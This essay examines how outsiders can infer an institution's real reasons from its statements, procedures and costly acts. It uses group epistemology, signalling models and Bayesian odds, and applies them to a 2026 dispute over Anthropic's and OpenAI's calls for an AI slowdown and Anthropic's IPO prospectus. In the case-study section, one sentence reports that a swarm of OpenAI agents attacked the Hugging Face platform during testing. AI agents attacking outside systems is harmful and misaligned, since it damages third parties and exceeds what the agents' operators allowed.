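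*Misreading Law, Misreading Democracy* rejects what it calls "cheap intent skepticism" even for Congress. It argues that groups like Congress plainly make decisions, and that looking for their intent means looking for the meaning of those decisions, using evidence of the legislative context rather than imagined minds. This is a reasonable reply about *what* a body decided, but it helps less with *why*. Everyone may agree that the hospital's board meant to close the maternity ward and move births elsewhere, even if its nine members had three different reasons for doing so.

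The answer varies between institutions, and even between decisions by the same institution. If a founder decides and the board only approves, the company's motive is the founder's. If directors vote on the premises for a decision, or adopt written findings and act on them, it makes sense to speak of the company's own reason. If nine members of a hospital board vote for a proposal for three different reasons, the hospital may have no reason of its own beyond theirs. In that case, "safety was the hospital's reason" and "money was the hospital's real reason" are both wrong.

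An announced reason can matter even when no single motive lies behind it. The legal scholar Bell argues that a legislature's explanation of a statute deserves legal recognition, whatever it reveals about members' desires, because the legislature proclaimed it and must explain its laws. A company owes the public less than a legislature does, but people can still ask it to act consistently with the reason it gave.

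### How a company could know its own reasons

A company's statements about itself depend on what its members can find out. Schwengerer (2025), in *Inferential collective self-knowledge*, imagines Microsoft announcing at a press conference that it wants to buy more companies, and a reporter asking "How do you know?" It would be strange to ask this of a person talking about her own wants, but Microsoft's spokesman could easily answer that the shareholders had discussed expansion and voted for it.

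Schwengerer contrasts two kinds of evidence the spokesman might use to work out what Microsoft wants. He could infer it from what Microsoft has been doing lately, as one might conclude that a man who leaves his spinach dislikes it. Or he could infer it from the meeting that produced the decision. Schwengerer thinks groups usually know their attitudes in the second way, from the causes of those attitudes rather than their effects.

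Listeners normally give such statements some credit. When a company publishes a mission statement, people may question its sincerity, but they rarely suggest that the company is mistaken about its own goals. Schwengerer explains this by the company's access to evidence. He accepts that on most theories of group attitudes, "Whoever has the evidence can make a reliable inference." Insiders usually have better evidence because they were at the meeting or can read the minutes, but they lose much of that advantage when the organisation forms its positions in ways they can't see.

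Schwengerer's *Transparent Self-Knowledge for Groups* also explores a different model, based on Evans's observation that people find out whether they expect a third world war by thinking about world politics. Apple might likewise find out whether it believes its next iPhone will succeed by reviewing its market research. This method may work for current beliefs, but it is an unreliable guide to past motives, as much for companies as for individuals.

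Philosophers disagree about whether any of this is *self*-knowledge. Schwengerer argues that a group can know its own mind even when no member does. In his example, a physicist proves one half of a result and a mathematician proves the other, without telling each other. An assistant who understands neither proof then publishes a paper they wrote in advance, which announces what the group intends to research next if the result holds. None of the three knows that the group has this intention, but Schwengerer thinks the group itself knows.

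Peterson (2022), in *Groups that Fly Blind*, replies that the three would shrug if anyone asked them about the plan. None of them is about to act on it either, so it is doubtful that the group has the intention, let alone knows it does. He argues that the group is at most in a position to form one. More generally, he argues that when a group reasons about its own beliefs, its members do the reasoning, so they will know whatever the group knows.

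The example is artificial, but companies produce something similar whenever a lawyer writes one paragraph of an announcement, the safety team writes another, and an assistant joins them. It would be hard to say who knows that the finished explanation is true. Peterson thinks it matters morally when a group doesn't know why it acts. We judge a man who fawns on his boss less harshly if he doesn't know why he does it, and such a group also seems less responsible, and less able to change. For an outsider, Peterson's view is more useful, because she can only question members and read files.

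How much a company's directors can know about its reasons depends on how they made the decision. If they voted on each premise, the minutes may contain most of the explanation. If they voted only on the conclusion, nobody saw how the company's reason formed, not even the directors. Each director knows what she was thinking, but she may be wrong about what moved her, as the experiments on individuals suggest, and she knows her colleagues' reasons only from what they said.

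So insiders may have much more evidence than outsiders, but not a special kind of evidence. Companies differ from people in this respect. Cassam (2017), in *What asymmetry?*, argues that people's knowledge of themselves differs from their knowledge of others in the kinds of evidence they typically use. The woman who hears the words "have another" in her head beside her son's crib can only describe them, whereas a company can hand over its minutes, drafts and emails and let outsiders interview its directors. An outsider who has all of this may understand a decision better than most of the company's employees, including the spokeswoman who has to explain it.

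An institution's records can be unreliable even when outsiders can read them. Solan lists the standard complaints about legislative records: they often conflict, they don't represent all members' views, and someone may have planted parts of them to influence judges later. A director who expects a lawsuit has a similar reason to get a helpful sentence into the board minutes.

### How words and practice drift apart

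A company's explanation can fail to match its conduct without anyone having lied, though critics tend to look for a liar. In 1974 Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how people learn at work, distinguished a person's *espoused theory*, her account of how she would act, from her *theory-in-use*, the assumptions that actually govern what she does. According to the profile *Chris Argyris*, theories-in-use tend to be tacit, and Argyris and Schön compared them to the rules of grammar, which people can follow all their lives without being able to state them.

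Suppose the managers of an AI company all believe that any researcher can stop a launch, but the researchers have learned from experience to raise small worries early and to keep quiet about large ones in launch week. A manager who tells a journalist that anyone can stop a launch is sincerely describing the espoused theory. The researchers may never have put the rule they actually follow into words. *Action science and organizational learning* (Argyris, 1995) describes how people's theories of action can unintentionally create "defensive routines" that inhibit learning in an organisation. If nobody raises a large worry in launch week, the managers never see their rule fail. A journalist would learn more by asking when a researcher last stopped a launch and what happened to her afterwards.

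Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that many formal structures exist because laws, professions or public opinion treat them as the proper way to run an organisation. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy and resources, and is more likely to survive. But these structures may do little to help the daily work, or may hinder it. Organisations therefore *decouple* the structure from the work, keeping the official structure while the work goes on much as before. They also reduce inspection and rely instead on "a logic of confidence and good faith".

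A hospital might set up a safety committee because regulators expect one. Its members are conscientious and meet every quarter, but nobody sends them the staffing figures for the maternity ward. The chair and the ward's managers can both be sincere when the chair says that the hospital takes safety seriously and the managers assume that the committee would have told them about any problem.

Decoupling also affects what an outsider can learn by comparing companies. In *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, Boxenbaum reviews the related claim that organisations grow alike as they conform to the same expectations. If five AI companies publish similar safety policies, an outsider can't tell from the similarity alone whether five groups of people reached the same conclusion or whether the companies published them because serious AI companies are now expected to have such a policy.

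Stated and actual motives can also differ when people want the same thing for different reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle's standard example, from 1983, is the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. Yandle came to think that this was common. Cato Institute's *Revisiting Bootleggers and Baptists* reports his conclusion that social regulation lasts when two such groups both demand it, and says he found more examples in environmental policy and interstate trucking. Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025) reprints a passage in which he adds that a carefully written regulation can protect an industry from competition while citizens believe it serves only the public.

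Yandle was writing about separate groups, but both can work for one company. Suppose an AI company campaigns for a law requiring developers to get a licence. Its safety researchers want the law because they fear an accident. Its strategy department wants it because small rivals couldn't afford the licence. The researchers write the public statement and believe what it says. A critic who then finds a memo from the strategy department has found a real motive, but hasn't shown that safety was a pretext. If the company would have campaigned only with the support of both departments, it acted for both reasons.

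The details of the proposal may tell the critic more. The bootlegger wants a ban on legal sales, but he doesn't want people to stop drinking. So the critic can look for provisions on which the researchers and the strategists would disagree, such as a high fee that does nothing to prevent accidents, and see which side the company took.

### When a group lies

Companies sometimes lie, and the philosopher Jennifer Lackey has given the best-known account of how. She defines a group as lying to someone if it states something to them that it believes is false and intends to deceive them about it. A group can make the statement jointly or through an authorised spokesperson, so it can be lying even when its spokesperson is sincere.

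The definition depends on what it means for a group to believe something. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Do Groups Know* gives the example of BP's assurance that the chemicals it used to clean up an oil spill were safe. If that was a lie, BP must have believed they were unsafe. Some philosophers think a group believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept as the group's view. Lackey objects that, on this account, the directors of a tobacco company could all privately think that smoking is deadly, formally agree that the company's position is that it is safe, and then tell the public so without lying.

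She therefore holds that, roughly, a group believes something if a significant percentage of its *operative members* actually believe it and their grounds for believing it fit together. Operative members are those with the relevant authority in the group.

Under this definition, the three directors' company would run a serious risk of lying if it carried on and announced that the tests had found no danger. Anna and Ben both think the tests did find one, so the company believes there is a danger as long as their grounds don't conflict. If it makes the announcement to deceive the public, it is lying, even though Clara believes every word and the announcement accurately gives her reason for her vote. If a press officer wrote the announcement after hearing only Clara, and the other directors never saw it, the company may not have intended to deceive anyone, but it would still have told the public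 something that most of its board thinks is false.

Marsili (2023), in *Group Assertions and Group Lies*, objects that Lackey's account of group assertion can't separate lying from misleading. The difference often matters with stated motives. For example, a hospital might say, "Patient safety is our first priority, and we have decided to close the ward." This suggests that safety was the reason for the closure without saying so. A critic who calls it a lie makes it easy for the hospital to deny the charge, and would do better to ask the hospital to state its reason outright.

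### Questions about the decision

An outsider who wants to know an institution's motive should first ask who made the decision. The people who voted may have had less influence than those who chose the options, wrote the briefing, or made it clear beforehand which result the chair expected. If a committee or an executive acted on delegated authority, the full board's reasons for approving the action may explain little about why it was taken.

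The next question is what procedure they followed. Did they vote only on the conclusion, or did they settle the facts first? Had an earlier vote already committed them? If they adopted written findings, did they do so before choosing what to do, or did a lawyer write the findings afterwards to fit the decision?

It also helps to ask who drafted the public statement, when, and which of the people who made the decision read it before it was released, and to compare earlier drafts. If "cost" appears beside "safety" in the first draft but is missing from the third, the person who deleted it can explain why.

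Finally, the outsider should ask who dissented and what they disagreed with. Dissenters have interests too, and may remember the meeting in their own favor, but they have less reason than the winners to protect the official explanation. The outsider needs to know their reasons as well as their number. When the AI company pauses after a vote on the premises, Ben and Clara both object. A journalist who hears only that two of the three directors opposed the pause will probably conclude that the board didn't believe in the danger. If she asks Ben which premise he rejected, she will learn that he and Anna both believed in the danger.

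## Weighing a stated reason as evidence

A journalist may find out who made a decision, how they voted and who objected, and still have only the company's word for why. She must then decide how far the company's explanation should change her mind. A statement can be true and still be very weak evidence, so it isn't enough to ask whether she believes the company. Economists have studied when words carry information, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how much.

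### Talk that costs nothing

*Cheap talk* is a statement that takes no effort and carries no penalty, whether true or false. It can still be informative. If a friend says she will meet you at the station's north entrance, you can believe her because she gains nothing by misleading you. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that when the speaker's and listener's interests partly differ, the speaker can convey less the further apart those interests are, even to a clever listener who knows exactly what the speaker wants.

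Their standard example can be adapted to an AI company and a regulator, with invented numbers. The company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 100. The regulator doesn't, and thinks every level equally likely. The regulator wants the strictness of the rules to match the danger, so a danger of 40 calls for a strictness of 40. The company wants rules 10 points stricter, perhaps because they would hurt its rivals more. Each side's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the gap between the rules it wants and the rules it gets.

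If the regulator believed whatever number the company gave, the company would add 10. The regulator would expect this and subtract 10, so the company would add 20, and soon the regulator would learn nothing from the exact numbers. But the company can still credibly report whether the danger is below or above 30. If it reports "below", the regulator sets a strictness of 15, the middle of that range. If it reports "above", the regulator sets 65. A company with a danger of 20 wants a strictness of 30, which is closer to 15 than to 65, so it tells the truth. A company with a danger of 50 wants 60, which is closer to 65, so it tells the truth too.

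If the company wanted rules only 5 points too strict, it could convey three levels of danger instead of two. If it wanted rules 25 or more points too strict, the regulator could learn nothing from its statements. These are best cases, since a regulator who expects the statements to be uninformative may ignore them.

It helps to ask what the speaker gains by being believed on a particular point, because a claim is stronger evidence when it goes against the speaker's interest. If a company profits from sounding dangerous, its reassurances are stronger evidence than its warnings. AI companies may profit from sounding both dangerous and safe, because regulators, customers and investors all hear the same statements. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that a second audience can make a speaker more honest if a lie that pleases one audience would hurt the speaker with the other.

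### Acts that only some would find worthwhile

A stated reason is stronger evidence when the speaker also does something an insincere speaker would avoid. Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market shows why. Employers would pay an able worker 2 and a less able one 1, but can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful in this model, but able people find it easier. A year of it takes effort equivalent to 0.5 in wages for an able person and 1 for a less able person. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. An able person gets the education because the extra 1 in wages outweighs 0.75 of effort. A less able person doesn't, because it would take 1.5 of effort to gain the same 1. Employers can therefore treat the education as evidence of ability.

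The certificate is informative because studying is harder for one kind of person than for the other. If it were equally hard for everyone, employers would learn nothing from the certificate, however hard it was to earn. In the same way, a *costly signal* of a motive is an act that an agent with the claimed motive would find more worthwhile than an agent without it would. An expensive advertising campaign about safety is a poor signal, because a company can win the money back in sales whatever its motive. Holding back a profitable product on the grounds that it might be dangerous is a better one. A company that fears the danger gets something it wants in return for the lost revenue, while one that doesn't fear it gets only the good publicity.

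### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, turns these ideas into arithmetic. Its simplest form uses odds:

*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under its rival. Suppose an outsider wants to know whether an AI company would slow down if its models became too dangerous, even if that significantly hurt its business. She starts at even odds. The probabilities in this example are invented.

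The company's chief executive publicly calls on the industry to slow down. The outsider thinks a company that would slow down has a 0.9 probability of making such a call, and one that wouldn't has a 0.6 probability of making it for the publicity. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, so even odds become 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%. The company then takes a costly step, which the outsider gives a probability of 0.5 if the company would slow down and 0.1 if it wouldn't. That ratio is 5, so the odds become 7.5 to 1.

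| Evidence | Probability if it would slow down | Probability if it would not | Likelihood ratio | Chance that it would slow down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 50% |
| Public call to slow | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Costly step | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 88% |

Missing evidence counts too, and the absence of a statement that almost anyone would make is stronger evidence than its presence. If the company doesn't make the call, the estimated chance that it is sincere should fall from 50% to 20%, because on these figures nearly every sincere company would have made the call. If it makes the call but never takes the step, the chance falls from 60% to 45%.

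The result also depends on the outsider's starting estimate. A sceptic who began at 20% would reach only 27% after the call and 65% after the costly step. She and the first outsider agree on how strong the evidence is, and neither is being unreasonable, but they still disagree about the company.

### Counting the same thing twice

The outsider multiplied the two ratios, which is right only if the pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that under either hypothesis, learning about one wouldn't change how likely she thought the other was. Suppose any company that takes the step also makes a speech about it. Once she knows about the step, the speech gives her no more evidence, so the odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 83% rather than 88%.

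That is a small correction, but repeated statements need a much larger one. If a chief executive makes ten speeches calling for a slowdown and the outsider treats each as new evidence, she ends up 98% sure. But if he would repeat himself whatever his motive, the last nine speeches add no evidence, and she should stay at the 60% she reached after the first.

She can go equally wrong by forgetting that a company, like the one that campaigned for licences, may want the same thing for both safety and profit. Suppose she finds an internal memo saying that an industry-wide slowdown would be good for profits. If a sincere company has a 70% chance of producing such a memo and an insincere one has an 80% chance, the memo lowers her estimate that the company is sincere only from 60% to 57%.

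More importantly, if a slowdown is profitable, an insincere company is much more likely to take part in one. Suppose the probability of taking the step rises from 0.5 to 0.6 for a sincere company and from 0.1 to 0.4 for an insincere one. The step now raises her estimate from 60% to only 69%. Critics who find a commercial advantage in a supposedly selfless act have usually shown only that the act is weak evidence of a safety motive.

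### The autumn of 2026

Both kinds of mistake were common in a public dispute about Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Anthropic already planned to sell shares to the public, and on 1 June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially sent a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American agency that oversees share sales.

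Over the summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. In September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". On 10 September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how the companies' lawyers would describe the end of civilisation as a risk to investors.

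Two days later Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His stated reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then having companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and finally seeking a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators.

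Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about the pace and promised to admit evaluators too. He told *Fortune* that OpenAI would no longer list its shares that year because doing so would be "ill-advised" with so much happening on safety.

Anthropic went ahead and filed the public version of its prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective investors, on 26 October. Reuters had seen a draft in late September. The public version included a warning that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The next day Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to Amodei. According to Common Dreams' *Warren Warns AI Giant Could Leave 'Americans Holding the Bag'*, she argued that the risks needed more scrutiny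 before Anthropic went public, since millions of people would soon own its shares through retirement funds. She added that public pension funds had already expressed concern, and asked for answers by 3 November.

Anthropic listed on 19 November. According to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026), it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17% higher. Amodei rang the opening bell and promised to take as long as necessary to make AI systems safe.

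### What the critics think the warnings are for

Many people thought the warnings were publicity. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* that the companies seemed to want to please investors before their listings. Common Dreams reported that on the eve of Anthropic's listing, a coalition of AI safety advocates, lawyers and scientists said Anthropic "uses safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". The coalition still thinks the danger is real, and it considers Anthropic reckless.

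Others suspected that the companies wanted rules that would protect them from competitors. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises President Trump on technology, repeatedly called the push for regulation "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape the rules to serve themselves. Sacks and another investor, Bill Gurley, pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Rolfes thought the companies were protecting their position and "using the safety as the reason". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which similarly accused Washington of wanting a monopoly.

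A slowdown might also save money. The Korean journalist 정 (2026) discusses a *Wall Street Journal* analysis in *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* and notes that companies could spend less on training new models while still selling the ones they have. That would make them look more profitable just before a listing. The *Hindustan Times* argued that none of Amodei's proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic, because its models were already good enough for most of its business customers. A pause might help the company if it also slowed the makers of cheaper open models.

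Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms happening now, such as the use of AI in weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over its approach to safety, had nearly the opposite worry. He told the Associated Press that the talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" the public's willingness to do something about extinction.

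These critics can't all be right about the companies' motives, and several have their own interests at stake. Sacks and Gurley invest in technology companies. Jensen Huang, who complained of excessive alarm, runs Nvidia, which would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. Self-interest is as much a reason to discount their reassurances as it is to discount Amodei's warnings.

Shoker's charge is also mostly about the effect of the warnings. She may be right that existential risk is a more comfortable subject for AI companies than weapons, but people often benefit from a change of subject they didn't plan. Amodei's list of dangers in the September essay includes cyberattacks and economic disruption.

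### What the companies reply

Amodei anticipated the criticism in the September essay, writing that Anthropic had warned about risks and asked for regulation even when people accused it of hype, "doomerism" or regulatory capture. A spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed instead to her company's conduct, saying it had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

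Anthropic's reply is a good answer to the claim that it made its concern up for the listing, but a poor answer to the claim about regulatory advantage, because Anthropic has had competitors since it was founded.

The timing of the essay is weak evidence for either explanation of why Amodei published it, because both would lead us to expect it in almost the same month. He published it between a draft filing and a listing, when a publicist might have advised it. This was also after the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation, when a frightened person would have wanted to speak.

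Altman's decision to delay OpenAI's listing, which he attributed to safety, shows that an apparent sacrifice can be very weak evidence of a motive. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready before the following year, and 정 cites a *New York Times* report from June that OpenAI was considering a delay because of its valuation. Safety may have been on Altman's mind in September, but if OpenAI would have waited anyway, safety wasn't an operative reason for waiting, and the delay is little evidence of what OpenAI would give up for it.

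In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Even a sympathetic judge might accept only part of that claim. The blogger thezvi, who thinks the dangers of AI are severe, finds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it requires a sacrifice and sometimes doesn't. Pauses and cancelled releases are better evidence of motive than essays, though an outsider has to check what the company gave up each time.

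### Warnings older than the companies

The most forceful defence is *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), in which the blogger Scott Alexander calls the stories about hype, distraction and regulatory capture "clearly false". He argues that AI experts outside the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that the alleged plots would be "incredibly dumb".

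For the experts, Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. He also cites Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the field's highest prize for their work on the technology behind today's AI. The third winner, Yann LeCun, isn't worried, and Alexander notes drily that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company. Some people have also left AI companies to warn about the danger. One of them, Kokotajlo, risked $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI. That is a costly signal in Spence's sense, because someone who wasn't frightened would have had little reason to risk the money.

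This evidence is good but imperfect. Alexander counts Hinton as unaffiliated, although he worked at Google until 2023. The news also covers people who leave a company out of fear but not those who leave out of boredom. Still, if the companies had invented the danger to sell software, it would be very surprising that so many academics believe in it, including two of the three most honoured people in the field. This is much stronger evidence against the claim that the fear is fake than against the claim that companies use a real fear for their own ends. In Bruce Yandle's example of the latter, bootleggers profited from bans on Sunday alcohol sales that Baptists sincerely supported.

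Alexander's evidence about Amodei's past is more personal. In October 2013, when Amodei had no job in the technology industry, he took part in a long recorded debate with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and others about the danger of superintelligent AI. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he mainly worked on safety. He feared an arms race between companies and hoped they could be made to cooperate.

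The likelihood ratio here is large, because a man who feared AI might well spend an afternoon in 2013 debating how to survive it, while a man who only later discovered that such fears were good for business had no reason to. It is hard to see how the conversation could have been marketing for a company he founded in 2021.

The case for Altman is less clear. In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The post is good evidence of what he believed at the time. In November 2023, when OpenAI was famous and growing fast, he told an interviewer that he didn't expect people to go extinct. In September 2026 he was for slowing down. He may have changed his mind twice as the technology developed, or he may have said what suited the moment.

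The remaining argument, that a plot would be dumb, is some evidence against one, but companies do adopt bad plans, and it isn't obvious that this one was bad. It did have risks. Share prices around the world dipped on the Monday after Amodei's essay, according to Olson, and Sacks talked of the "mother of all product-liability lawsuits". Frightened politicians might halt the industry, and Trump rejected the regulation that the companies were supposedly seeking. But Rolfes called the plan "genius", and Anthropic then held the largest share sale in history. Its warnings may not have deterred investors at all, since they have little reason to pay less for a share because of a disaster that would make money useless.

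### Sincere fears and convenient rules

The technology investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, and also that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both can easily be true, though most people in the dispute overlooked this position. The evidence from 2013 supports a belief that AI is dangerous, but not the particular rules Amodei proposed in 2026, because in 2013 nobody had drafted them and he had no company for them to help.

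According to a *New Yorker* report that Alexander quotes, in 2017 Amodei hired a policy adviser at OpenAI who suggested a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body. This is recognisably the plan of September 2026, suggested nine years earlier, before Anthropic existed. So the general idea of companies agreeing to slow down together probably didn't come from Anthropic's commercial interests, though Amodei did have a stake in OpenAI's success when he took it up.

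The details of the plan might distinguish a frightened company from a greedy one. In the September essay, Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is reasonable to want, and competitors may not accept any other kind of slowdown. But it also means that Anthropic gives up little by supporting the plan, so its support is little evidence of sincerity. The Hindustan Times notes that Amodei also wanted the government to let companies discuss limits without breaking competition law. Companies that sincerely wanted to slow down together would need this permission, but a cartel would too, so the request doesn't help to tell them apart.

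Sacks thought that if the companies really believed superintelligence was dangerous, they could simply agree not to build it. This test is unfair to a company that would give up a great deal of money to reduce the danger but sees no point in stopping alone while its rivals carry on. Ben, the director who voted against a pause because a rival would build the same thing, believed in the danger as firmly as Anna did.

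The choice of evaluators is more revealing, because a company that wanted only the appearance of oversight would prefer to choose its own inspectors. Conrad Stosz, who used to run the government agency that tests AI models, noted in September that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from that agency and planned to set their own terms and choose their own evaluators. He now works for an organisation that evaluates AI models, so he has an interest too. By 30 November, Amodei was calling for mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. That counts in his favour, since a company gains less from a test it can't refuse.

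The rules as he described them would apply to "frontier" companies, those with the most advanced models. Small start-ups would escape the rules as long as they stayed small, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wants to crush them. Anthropic could still want the rules in order to keep its lead over the companies just behind it.

Dave Karpf, a historian of technology predictions, thinks the question of Amodei's sincerity has distracted people from a better one, which is why the industry should regulate itself at all. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow. An honest person with a large financial stake can still write rules that favour himself, and others may notice this before he does.

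### What a prospectus adds

Some readers took the warning in Anthropic's prospectus as proof of sincerity, because a company can say what it likes in an essay but can be sued over a prospectus. A commentary published on The State of AI, a small website, makes this argument well: Anthropic had talked about existential risk for five years with little to lose, and the talk had even helped its brand, whereas a prospectus is a legal statement to people deciding whether to buy.

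Investors who lose money can sue a company for leaving a serious risk out of its prospectus, but they will have a much harder time suing because it listed a risk that never happened. In the Hindustan Times, the securities lawyer John Coffee notes that disclosures signed off by the SEC limit a company's liability for fraud if something goes badly wrong. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to list anything that could conceivably go wrong. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that sprawling lists are common.

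Anthropic's risk section was still long. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* compares its 93 pages of risks, out of 335, with 38 pages in the filing by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Reuters, in Business Standard's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), found that few companies, if any, had ever warned investors of human extinction. But few chief executives have spent the autumn warning the public about it, and after the September essay, a prospectus that didn't mention the danger would have helped any lawyer who later wanted to sue. If the probability of such a warning was 0.99 with directors who believed it and 0.95 with directors who didn't (invented numbers again), reading it would raise an outsider's confidence that the directors believed it from 50% to 51%.

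Anthropic also worded its statement cautiously, writing that people inside and outside the company had *raised concerns* that sufficiently advanced AI could pose such risks without appropriate safeguards. That is true whether or not the directors share those concerns. DMNews observes that people who want to stop AI treat the sentence as a confession and ignore its conditions. Warren's letter quoted it alongside Amodei's essay, but the two aren't independent admissions, because the company would have had to disclose the risk once its chief executive had described it. Her argument still holds because it doesn't depend on Amodei's motive. Pension savers ought to know what they are buying, whether the danger is real or he has exaggerated it.

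Since the law mainly punishes omissions and false reassurance, a prospectus is most useful as evidence where the company reassures investors or states a fact that someone could check. The founders' description of Anthropic in the same filing as "a deeply values-driven organization" doesn't count, because American courts rarely let anyone sue over such vague praise. But Anthropic told investors that new models drive its customers' usage, and so its revenue. This is some evidence against the charge that it would lose little by slowing down, although a company listing its risks has some reason to overstate its dependence on new products.

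Anthropic's filing also disclosed that the company had recently delayed the start of training for a new model by more than a month. When Amodei's essay announced a six-week delay on 30 November, many reports treated it as news. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out that investors had been able to read about it since October: "Same fact, two audiences." An outsider who counts the filing and the essay as two sacrifices is counting one delay twice. The filing does make it more likely that the delay happened, because a false claim would carry legal risk. Even *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is very sceptical, accepts this. It is harder to tell why the delay happened. The reason Anthropic gave in the filing was to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, from theft. A company might want that protection because it feared what thieves would do with the weights, or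 simply because it didn't want to lose its most valuable property.

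## Testing whether a stated reason is a pretext

Judges often face cases like Anthropic's training delay, in which the reason is harder to establish than the act. An employer admits that it dismissed somebody, or a town admits that it refused a building permit, and the two sides argue only about why. The judge didn't witness the decision and can't count on the institution to confess. American courts have spent decades working out what other evidence to look at, and an outsider can use most of their methods.

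### Where judges look

In 1971 Arlington Heights, a suburb of Chicago, refused to rezone a plot of land where a non-profit developer wanted to build 190 homes for people on low and moderate incomes. The village said that it had always reserved the land for single-family houses, that neighbours had bought their homes on that understanding, and that its policy allowed denser housing mainly as a buffer between houses and businesses. The developer said the real reason was race. Only 27 of the village's 64,000 residents were black, and many of the new tenants probably would have been.

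In *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977), the Supreme Court held that the developer had to show that race was one of the village's motives, but did not have to show that it was the only or main one, since public bodies rarely act for a single purpose. The Court also listed kinds of evidence that could help prove such a motive.

A judge can start with the *effects* of a decision and ask whether it hurts one group more than others. Occasionally the effects are so lopsided that only prejudice could explain them, but usually they only justify looking further. The *background* matters too, particularly if the same body has made earlier decisions for bad reasons. The *sequence of events* can also be evidence. If Arlington Heights had allowed apartments on the land for years and then changed the rules when it heard about the project, its explanation would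 have looked much weaker. Judges also look for *departures from normal practice*. The body may have skipped a step, such as a hearing, or made a decision that went against its usual standards. Finally, judges read *statements made at the time* in minutes, reports and speeches.

The village won. Its refusal fell more heavily on black people, but the zoning dated from 1959 and the buffer policy was older than the project. The planning commission had held extra hearings, partly to let the developer add to its case, and officials had talked almost entirely about zoning.

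This shows that the village didn't depart from its rules to keep the project out, but it shows much less about why the village had those rules. If officials in 1959 had chosen single-family zoning to keep poor or black families away, their successors could have followed normal procedure and produced the same result. An outsider who finds no irregularities should therefore ask who made the rules and when.

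### Getting the institution to commit itself

Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in a round of lay-offs in 1964. He thought the company's employment practices were racist and joined a protest that blocked the roads to its factory with parked cars. When the company advertised for mechanics the next year, he applied. It turned him down and gave the blockade as its reason.

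In *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973), the Supreme Court set out three steps for hiring discrimination cases. First, the applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a job the employer was trying to fill, that he didn't get it, and that the employer kept looking for people with similar qualifications. The employer must then explain the decision by giving a legitimate reason. Finally, the applicant can try to show that this reason is a pretext.

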